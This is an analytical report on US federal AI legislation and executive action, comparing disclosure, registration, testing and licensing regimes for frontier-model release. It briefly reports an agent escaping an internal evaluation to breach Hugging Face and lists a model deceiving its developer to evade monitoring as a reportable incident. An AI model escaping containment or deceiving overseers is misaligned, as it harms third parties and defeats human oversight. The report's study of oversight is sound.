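# Would US Federal AI Legislation Require Safety Evaluation or a Licence Before Release?

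## How can a law control what an AI developer builds and releases?

As of early December 2026, no US federal statute requires an AI developer to pass a safety evaluation or obtain a licence before releasing a model. Several bills before Congress would change this, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would forbid the release of an advanced model until the government approves it. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave assessment to private organizations and set no binding federal safety standards. All three would give the government some power over a dangerous model.

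These bills concern frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models and which legislators usually define by the computing power used to train them. The idea of licensing such models is older than any of the bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that OpenAI openly advocated it in 2023. The federal government later opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, but several states did so anyway. Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes a California statute, in effect since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's version takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly compliance audits from 2028. Tam writes that the federal proposals "have yet to become law".

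### The legal instruments

Legislators have eight main instruments for controlling what a developer does. In rough order of force, they are:

- A disclosure duty, which obliges the developer to publish information or give it to the government. Often the information is a safety framework, the developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. An incident report is a disclosure that an event sets off: the developer must notify the government within a fixed time that, for example, someone has stolen a model.
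- A cybersecurity mandate, which obliges the developer to protect a model, the systems around it or its weights against theft, tampering or escape. The weights are the trained numbers that make up the model, and whoever copies them has the model.
- A compliance audit, in which an outsider checks whether the developer did what its own safety framework says. A weak framework, faithfully followed, passes.
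- An adequacy assessment, in which an outsider judges whether the safeguards are good enough, whatever the developer's framework says.
- Mandatory testing, also called pre-deployment evaluation, which obliges the developer to have a model tested for dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards before release. Whether a bad result stops the release is a separate matter, and the statute has to settle it.
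- A duty of care, which obliges the developer to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. A court or regulator decides, usually after the harm, whether the steps were reasonable.
- A stop order, or emergency order, by which an official suspends or restricts a particular model because of an imminent danger.
- Licensing, which forbids an activity until an authority approves it, and leaves the authority free to refuse. Registration looks similar and is much weaker: the developer must file a form first, but the authority cannot turn down a complete filing.

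The order is only rough. A duty of care requires no particular step before release, but damages after a disaster could cost a company far more than a licence application. A stop order can block a product entirely, but it applies only to a developer whose model has already raised concerns.

Most bills also combine several instruments. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September Senate negotiators wanted both a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. A bill's title is a poor guide to which instruments it contains. The full names of the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act both include the word "evaluation", but they use it for different activities. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private assessor reviews the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation of risks, while under the SAFE AI Act government staff test the model.

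### Four questions that tell them apart

Four questions distinguish these legal instruments more reliably than their names do: what act is unlawful, who judges the risk, what happens if the government does not respond, and who carries the burden of proof. The rules for food and medicine are a simple example.

| | Food label | Restaurant inspection | Drug approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What act is unlawful? | Selling food with a missing or false label | Breaking the hygiene code | Selling a new drug without approval |
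| Who judges the risk? | The buyer, from the printed facts | The health inspector | The Food and Drug Administration |
| What if the government says nothing? | The food stays on sale | The restaurant stays open | The drug stays off the market |
| Who carries the burden of proof? | The government, which must show that the label breaks the rules | The inspector, who must find a violation | The manufacturer, which must show that the drug is safe and works |

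Real regimes don't fit neatly into the table's categories. Most American restaurants need a permit to open, which is a modest licence, as well as inspections. Drug law has also changed what happens when the government doesn't respond to an application. Under the 1938 statute, an application for a new drug took effect after 60 days unless the government intervened. Since 1962, the manufacturer has had to wait for approval. This change alone would have made the law much stricter, even if the paperwork had stayed the same.

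Under a pure disclosure duty, an AI developer breaks the law by failing to publish. A developer that publishes an honest account of a dangerous model has complied, and the duty does not prevent it from releasing the model immediately. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would require a large developer to write and publish a safety framework and also to comply with it, so breaking its own plan would be an offence. Under a licensing law, the offence is releasing a model without approval, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

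The same July text has two judges of risk. The developer sets thresholds in its safety framework for when a capability counts as dangerous, assesses its models against them and decides whether to deploy. For the biggest developers, a private assessor with a government licence, called an independent verification organization (IVO), then judges whether the result is acceptable. "Acceptable" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Two competent assessors could weigh a large, likely benefit against a small chance of mass death and reach opposite answers, so who applies this loose standard matters nearly as much as its wording.

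The effect of government silence is the easiest of the four to overlook. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release, within 30 days and a possible 30 more. Release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. But the developer may go ahead if the government misses its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a trade-press report. An understaffed agency could therefore let models out without a finished review. Under a licence with no such default, the same delay would keep models off the market, even if nobody intended a moratorium.

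The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is uncertain, as it usually is in AI. To issue an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to find that an activity, in the words of Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". If the evidence is thin, the model stays available, whereas under a licensing system the developer has to show that the model is safe and would be refused a licence on equally thin evidence. The difference is large because testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability far more easily than it can show that the model lacks one, since the testers may not have found the right prompt.

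### Training, internal use and release

A frontier model goes through three stages, and legislators can impose a duty at any of them. In training, the developer uses an enormous amount of computation to set the model's weights. In internal use, the developer's staff run the model to test it, write software or help build its successor. In deployment, or release, the developer makes the model available to others.

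The FRONTIER Act text before the U.S. House of Representatives defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer can bring in outside testers without deploying it. A developer may need to reassess catastrophic risk after the first release, because the bill's definition of a substantial modification can cover a new feature, a new way for customers to fine-tune the model or the publication of its weights. Publishing weights deserves special caution because a later order to the developer would not remove the copies other people already have.

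A rule that applies only at release does not cover what happens before it. In July 2026, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation, which used a model the company had not released. Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to report certain incidents and keep the ability to shut down their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. On that reading, the Hugging Face breach could fall outside the bill on both counts.

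A licence required only for release would have the same gap, because a company could keep its best model in-house and use it to build the next one without ever applying. Some proposals therefore impose requirements earlier. The SAFE AI Act would have the government test models before internal as well as external deployment, according to Hashim and colleagues. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline of possible legislation on 30 November that would require risk assessments even earlier, before a company trains an advanced model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he also raised a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build more advanced ones.

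An assessor working before training has no model to test, so they have to rely on the behaviour of smaller models, the developer's predictions and its security arrangements. A rule confined to training could also miss dangerous abilities that are discovered only when people start using the finished model, or when the developer connects it to new tools.

### A hypothetical release

Suppose a developer has taken in $6 billion in revenue and spent $12 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It has trained a model with 5 x 10^26 operations (arithmetic steps) and is about to release it to the public.

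The FRONTIER Act as introduced would cover this developer. The bill sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, and the model is at five times that threshold. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the count includes later substantial modifications as well as the original training run. The company also meets both criteria for a "very large" frontier developer, which are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. An IVO would assess the safeguards of developers in this tier.

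What a company must do before releasing a model depends on the type of law. If Congress enacted only a disclosure duty, the company could publish the required documents and release the model immediately. If Congress enacted the American AI Security Act and it covered the model, the company might have to wait up to 60 days for the National Security Agency's review, but could then release the model even if the agency had not finished. Under a licensing law, the company would have to wait for approval. In all three cases, its engineers may have been using the model for months before release, unless the law also covers internal use.

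### Drafts, bills, statutes, rules and orders

Many documents in this debate have "Act" in their titles, including some that nobody has introduced in Congress. The least precise are outlines and frameworks for laws that someone hopes to write. One example is Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which would require AI companies themselves to hold a federal charter. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the proposal does not define "AI company", which would make it hard for a court to apply.

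A discussion draft contains legislative wording, but no member has introduced it. It is meant to start a conversation and draw comments, according to the legal research group LawAI. The SAFE AI Act moved from outline to discussion draft within about two weeks. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), dated 19 November, Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking input on the text. The draft was out by 4 December.

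An introduced bill has a number and a committee but is not yet binding. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) traces what happened to the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released in June. They split it up so that each committee would get its own part. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised it, and the versions differ on basic points such as whether states may keep stricter laws, so any claim about the Act needs to give the date of the version it describes.

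A bill becomes a statute when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Bills not enacted by the end of a two-year Congress lapse, and the current one ends in early January 2027. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August, lists one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with sexual images published without consent.

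A statute may leave the most difficult decisions to an agency. An agency rule binds companies much as a statute does, if it stays within the power Congress granted. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, through the usual public notice and comment. Different administrations could write a strict rule or a weak one under the same statutory text.

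An executive order is the president's instruction to the federal government. Without authority from a statute or the Constitution, it cannot create a new licence for private companies, and the next president can revoke it. President Trump's order of 2 June on advanced AI security directs agencies to set up voluntary government access to models before release, and it explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, MeriTalk reports. The accord that he and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September has even less legal force. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press story, describes it as voluntary.

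## What does the federal government require before a release today?

No general federal rule currently requires an AI developer to test a model, or even tell the government about it, before release. An executive order on AI safety that President Biden signed in October 2023 imposed a partial requirement. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industrial supply for national defence. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. The company could still release the model if the results were bad. President Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting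 of AI models before release* (2026).

Since then the government has mostly relied on requests, made in a June 2026 executive order, an unpublished August framework and a September accord. It has also used a binding power, export control, against one company's models, which helps to explain why developers take the requests seriously.

### The order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the White House began to consider an order on advanced models. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the signing that day because he thought it might get in the way of America's lead over China. Officials had reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea.

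The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals largely with defending computer networks. Its one section on releases applies to a "covered frontier model", a category based on hacking ability, with no computing threshold. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify. Biological weapons and loss of human control are not among the criteria, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

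A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Under the text, this period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which is earlier than the public release that summaries often give as the endpoint. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

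The order makes no provision for a bad result. It sets no pass mark and gives no official the power to delay a release or demand a repair. The NSA director decides only whether a model is covered, not whether it is safe to release. A developer couldn't sue under the order if the government kept a model for 31 days, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

The order's disclaimer about mandatory licensing limits only what officials can do under that one section, so it does not rule out licensing models under other laws. A later clause preserves whatever authority agencies have under those laws, and the Commerce Department used one such authority ten days later.

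Some lawyers expected the order to change little. The law firm Haug Partners points out in *AI Regulation in Development?* (2026) that developers competing for customers may see no reason to wait 30 days, and that 30 days may be too short for adequate testing. The White House science office had insisted that the government was not overseeing all new models, and called such oversight overreach.

### The unpublished framework

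The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. A White House official told Semafor that the agencies finished on time (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Officials briefed selected companies on 4 August, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The administration did not publish the framework.

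Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from people who attended or heard about the briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either phrase. During the 30-day review, employees would have limited access to the model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. The government encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense because testing an early version may reveal little about the product people will use.

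The framework excludes open models, meaning those whose weights anyone can download, and so leaves out the releases that are hardest to undo.

The secrecy goes further than the order required. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. Hiding the test questions makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to look harmless. It is much harder to see why the procedure should be secret. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) points out that export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A company could work out its obligations without learning how the government would test its product.

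The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so a small developer may not know whether its model is exempt or is covered without the developer having been told. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right has called for the framework to be published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview.

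### CAISI's testing agreements

The Commerce Department tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), by agreement with developers. CAISI began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and took its present name in June 2025. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements let the institute look for problems and suggest fixes, but gave it no power to stop a release.

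Executive decisions created CAISI, so a future administration could shrink or abolish it the same way. The June order does not name CAISI. It gives the leading role to security agencies and the Treasury, and only a consultative role to Commerce.

House members have proposed establishing CAISI in law. The Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft that its sponsors later split up, would have done this and given the centre the power to make rules, according to Haug Partners. A bill that American Action Forum summarizes would direct the standards institute to set up the centre, define technical measures of AI safety and standardize red-teaming methods. A statute would make CAISI more durable and could make its funding more secure, but Congress would have to impose a separate requirement for developers to submit models.

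It would also have to pay for enough testers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), which comments on a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, argues that a release requirement run by CAISI would be only as strong as the centre's staff and tools. It adds that, with roughly five frontier companies to assess, the government might assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. This seems plausible for now, though the advantage would shrink if many more companies reached the frontier.

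### The White House Accord and the December deadline

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
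- An internal team checks that the monitoring and controls work, and fixes any problems.
- An independent outsider assesses whether they work as intended.
- A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord does not name an auditor or prescribe a common test. The auditor examines controls that the company has chosen, so the assessment is closer to a compliance audit than to a government safety test. The commitments do not require a favourable report before release. Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

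On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy on AI. The group is to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). At its launch it had no stated role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that its vice chair, Scott Kupor, has suggested a stronger system, in which auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He pointed to existing rules on product liability and corporate responsibility, and did not identify a new law that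 would let officials do this.

The Force met the signatories on 3 December and announced some dates. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Hashim and colleagues write that the Force set the December deadline. The White House statement, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), presents it as something the companies agreed to.

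The second description fits the legal position better because the accord is voluntary and the statement mentions no penalty for missing the deadline. The deadline applies only to hiring an auditor, so a company could sign the contract on 31 December and release a new model the next day, before the auditor had examined anything.

### The releases that the government held back

The government has nevertheless affected at least three releases in 2026. The first was Mythos, which Anthropic had made available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme. In the spring Anthropic wanted to admit more companies, and the White House refused. Anthropic complied, although the blogger thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that the White House had any legal authority over the decision.

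The second case had a legal basis in export controls. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a specific business that it needs a licence for a particular export. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic had to obtain an individual licence before sharing either model with any foreign national, anywhere in the world. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

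The government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain hacking tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June. For those 18 days, the two models were under a licence in the strict sense, because Anthropic could not share them with foreigners until an official agreed, and the official could refuse.

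The third case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI announced that it was releasing the model first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. News broke on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) sets out this sequence. OpenAI did not cite any legal order requiring the limited release.

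### What existing statutes allow

Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. Four existing laws are the obvious candidates for that basis, but none was written for this purpose.

**Export controls** are the strongest existing power. The letter of 12 June applied them to Anthropic under a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies". Digital Applied (2026), a technology firm, notes that the government had never before used this power on a commercially available AI model, and that Commerce had not yet written a regulation to implement it.

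The export-control power applies only to foreign countries and foreign nationals, so a developer that could verify citizenship could keep serving Americans under the same directive. Export rules also generally exclude software and technology that anyone can already obtain freely, so they are of little use once a developer has published a model's weights. They can apply even inside a company's US offices, however, because giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology can count as an export. VPN Central's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5* reports that legal analysts thought the directive raised new questions because it seemed to cover foreign nationals working inside the United States. The letter was withdrawn, and no court ruled on those questions. A future challenge would be difficult, since the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions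 from the statute under which courts usually review agency decisions.

**The Defense Production Act** lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other customers and collect information about industry. Biden used the second power in 2023 to impose a reporting duty on AI developers, and a president could probably revive that duty for as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act. The Act would be an awkward way to stop a release, because it is designed to get supplies to the government and restricts the use of its priority powers to control how a material is generally distributed in the civilian market. Before using them that way, the president must find, among other things, that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic to obtain its technology for military use, which is closer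 to the Act's intended purpose.

**Emergency economic powers** come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president must declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, and may then block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. An American company's release to American customers doesn't obviously involve such an interest, though sales to foreigners might. The act also exempts the exchange of "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they halted restrictions on TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app. It is unsettled whether a model's weights or answers count as informational materials, but a developer would argue that they do.

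**The FTC Act** forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer falsely claimed that its model had passed a safety test, the Federal Trade Commission could sue for deception. To challenge the release itself as unfair, the commission would have to show that the release was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. The commission can ask a court for an injunction against an imminent violation, but developers have no duty to tell it that a release is coming. It would also carry the burden of proof, often with little evidence, because hardly anyone outside the company would have used the model.

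### Is there already an approval system in effect?

On 4 December, Hashim and colleagues wrote in the AI newsletter Transformer that the MONITOR Act, a licensing bill, would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. They said this only in passing, but others had argued it at length. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post of 26 June, argues that the voluntary programme was in fact an involuntary preapproval system, and cites Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress similarly concludes that a series of steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did.

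In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said that the government had begun to choose which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied this, saying that the White House does not grant approval for private companies' releases. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the same story, adds that the White House also said cooperation is voluntary and the companies still decide when and how widely to release.

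The denial is mostly right about the law. Nobody has identified a federal law that OpenAI would have broken by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Under the June order, a developer can proceed if the government fails to respond to it.

It is much less convincing as a description of what companies did. OpenAI changed its launch plans at the government's request and waited about twelve days before a broad release. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced a competitor's best models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing might harm its business. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models. OpenAI's statement is stronger evidence of such pressure than the anonymous reports, since the company had no obvious reason to invent a request that delayed its product.

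Almost all of this evidence dates from before August. It shows that officials could hold back a release by asking, at least when the developer was large and had seen what happened to Anthropic. It is unknown whether officials have approved every major closed model since then, because the framework and its results are secret. Transformer's claim is therefore reasonable for the largest developers of closed models, but too broad for others. The framework does not cover developers of open models, and a company with less to fear from the federal government could decline to take part.

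Informal approval also has weaknesses that a statutory licence could avoid. The government publishes no criteria for developers to meet and gives no reasons they could appeal against. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use this discretion to favour a political ally or a company in which his family had invested. On 16 June, while the two models were still offline, EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quoted a statement in which Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but called for transparent procedures set out in statute and based on technical facts.

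## What do disclosure and incident-reporting duties demand?

A statute could replace such informal pressure with written duties to disclose. Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act is a detailed federal example. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill as H.R. 9925, with Trahan and four other members, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The provisions described here come from the July text.

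### What a developer would have to publish

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, starting one year after enactment or 90 days after the company first counts as large, whichever is later. The framework would have to explain how the developer handles nine matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security of model weights, incident response, and decisions about release and internal use.

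One of the nine topics the framework must cover comes close to a testing duty. The developer must describe how it uses a third party to assess the risk that a model will exceed the thresholds and whether the safeguards work. A developer that never consulted outsiders would struggle to write that part honestly. But the clause doesn't specify who the third party should be or how much time it should get with a model, and the developer could ignore its findings.

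Every frontier developer, including those too small to need a framework, would also need a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. Much of the report is ordinary product information, such as supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. The safety content consists of any catastrophic-risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. A smaller developer without a framework might therefore have no safety content to report.

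The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a developer could upload it at launch, before anyone outside the company has had time to read it. If the first customers have agreed to confidentiality for security reasons, the public version can wait until the wider release, as long as the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security receives the report by the time those customers get the model. This exception would suit a launch like that of Mythos, which went first to selected partners.

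Developers could redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, their methods of preventing risk, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted material for at least five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. A developer could not knowingly mislead readers in a transparency report, but this prohibition doesn't mention the framework itself. A reasonable statement made in good faith would not break this rule, even if it turned out to be wrong.

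### Incidents and internal use

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour are exempt.

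If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. It is unclear from the drafting whether this duty replaces the 72-hour report or adds to it. If it replaces the report, the Under Secretary might learn of the most serious incidents only after others do.

The bill does not define "loss of control". The term would probably cover the Hugging Face breach, because the agent escaped from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate, and the exemption for tests applies only to deception. A developer could still argue that it had not lost control of a model its staff could switch off.

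A deadline is also of little use if nobody notices the incident. The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, but section 4 does not separately require it to monitor models during training or testing. The developer's framework only has to explain how it identifies incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack on Hugging Face. If he is right, the 72 hours would have started late. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's own proposal to fix this in California's law by requiring monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could breach another company's security.

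Section 4 also covers models that are never released. A large developer would have to submit a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models at least every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the Under Secretary accepts. State attorneys general could opt in to receive these summaries and the incident reports. The public would get only anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, in yearly reports to Congress starting in January 2028.

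A developer that violated section 4 would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in, could sue for the penalty and an injunction.

### Who decides whether to release the model?

Under section 4, the developer decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, using thresholds it has chosen itself. Suppose one company treats a model as dangerous if it could help a novice make a pathogen, while another worries only about models that could help a trained virologist make a worse one. Both could comply with section 4, and each could release a model that the other would have held back. The Under Secretary must review incident reports and risk summaries, but section 4 does not allow the office to delay a launch in response. A separate power to issue emergency orders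 applies only when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

A company's duty to comply with its own framework can make it unlawful to release a model that fails a test, much as a mandatory testing law would. For example, a company's framework might promise not to release a model unless its safeguards block 95% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. If they blocked only 90% in testing, releasing the model would break federal law, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop it.

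But the company can change its promise without anyone's approval. It could lower the figure to 90% one day and launch the next. Section 4 requires it to publish a justification for any material change to the framework within 30 days, which could be four weeks after the launch. Making frameworks binding also gives lawyers a reason to keep them vague, because it is easier to show that a company broke a precise promise than a vague one. A binding framework could therefore be weaker than a voluntary one.

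The main check on that is the Under Secretary's duty to set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation and review them every year. The regulations must "at a minimum" address the matters in section 4, so they could apparently go further. A later Under Secretary could try to require every framework to include particular tests, or a commitment not to release a model that fails them. Since developers must comply with their frameworks, testing could become mandatory without another vote in Congress.

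It is uncertain whether this would survive a lawsuit, partly because of a gap in the drafting. Section 4 lists what a framework must satisfy but does not mention the regulations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says that frameworks must conform to the regulations, but a sponsor's summary is not law. The penalties, too, are for violations of section 4. A developer could therefore argue that a framework covering all nine matters is lawful even if it falls short of the regulations. A court might well reject that argument because it would make the regulations almost pointless, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding one sentence.

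Whether section 4 authorizes the substance of a regulation would be a harder question. Federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes after *Loper Bright* in 2024, and the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of great economic or political significance. A regulation that specified which dangers to test for and how to report the results would have a good chance of being upheld, because section 4 already refers to assessment. A rule that made release depend on an official's approval would probably fail, because section 4 doesn't provide for any decision by an official and Trahan's own office describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow".

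### Registration under section 4(k)

Section 4(k) looks at first like a licence requirement. Under it, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The prohibition covers training and internal use as well as release, so on paper it reaches further than a licence that applied only at launch.

However, the statement requires little information. The company gives its name and addresses, its significant owners and three contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or has done so in the past five years. The statement doesn't cover a model's abilities, test results or safeguards. Companies must renew it every year, or sooner if the details change or they transfer ownership of a model.

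The Under Secretary prescribes the form, publishes a list of companies that have filed and collects a fee meant only to offset the cost of running the register. The clause contains no standard for accepting or rejecting a complete statement, no waiting period and no power to revoke a registration because a model is dangerous. A company could therefore release even an extremely dangerous model after filing a truthful statement and paying the fee.

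A licence application would contain evidence about safety, which an official could find insufficient. Registration gives the government a record of who is building frontier models and whom to call in an emergency. That is useful, particularly if a new company reaches the frontier with little publicity, but registration involves no judgement about risk.

A developer that operates without a statement faces a penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A developer counts as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so for the smallest company covered, a full year's penalty would be about 1% of average annual AI spending. A prosecutor might seek the general penalty of $1 million a day instead, because registration is part of section 4, but courts usually apply the more specific provision.

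### The state models

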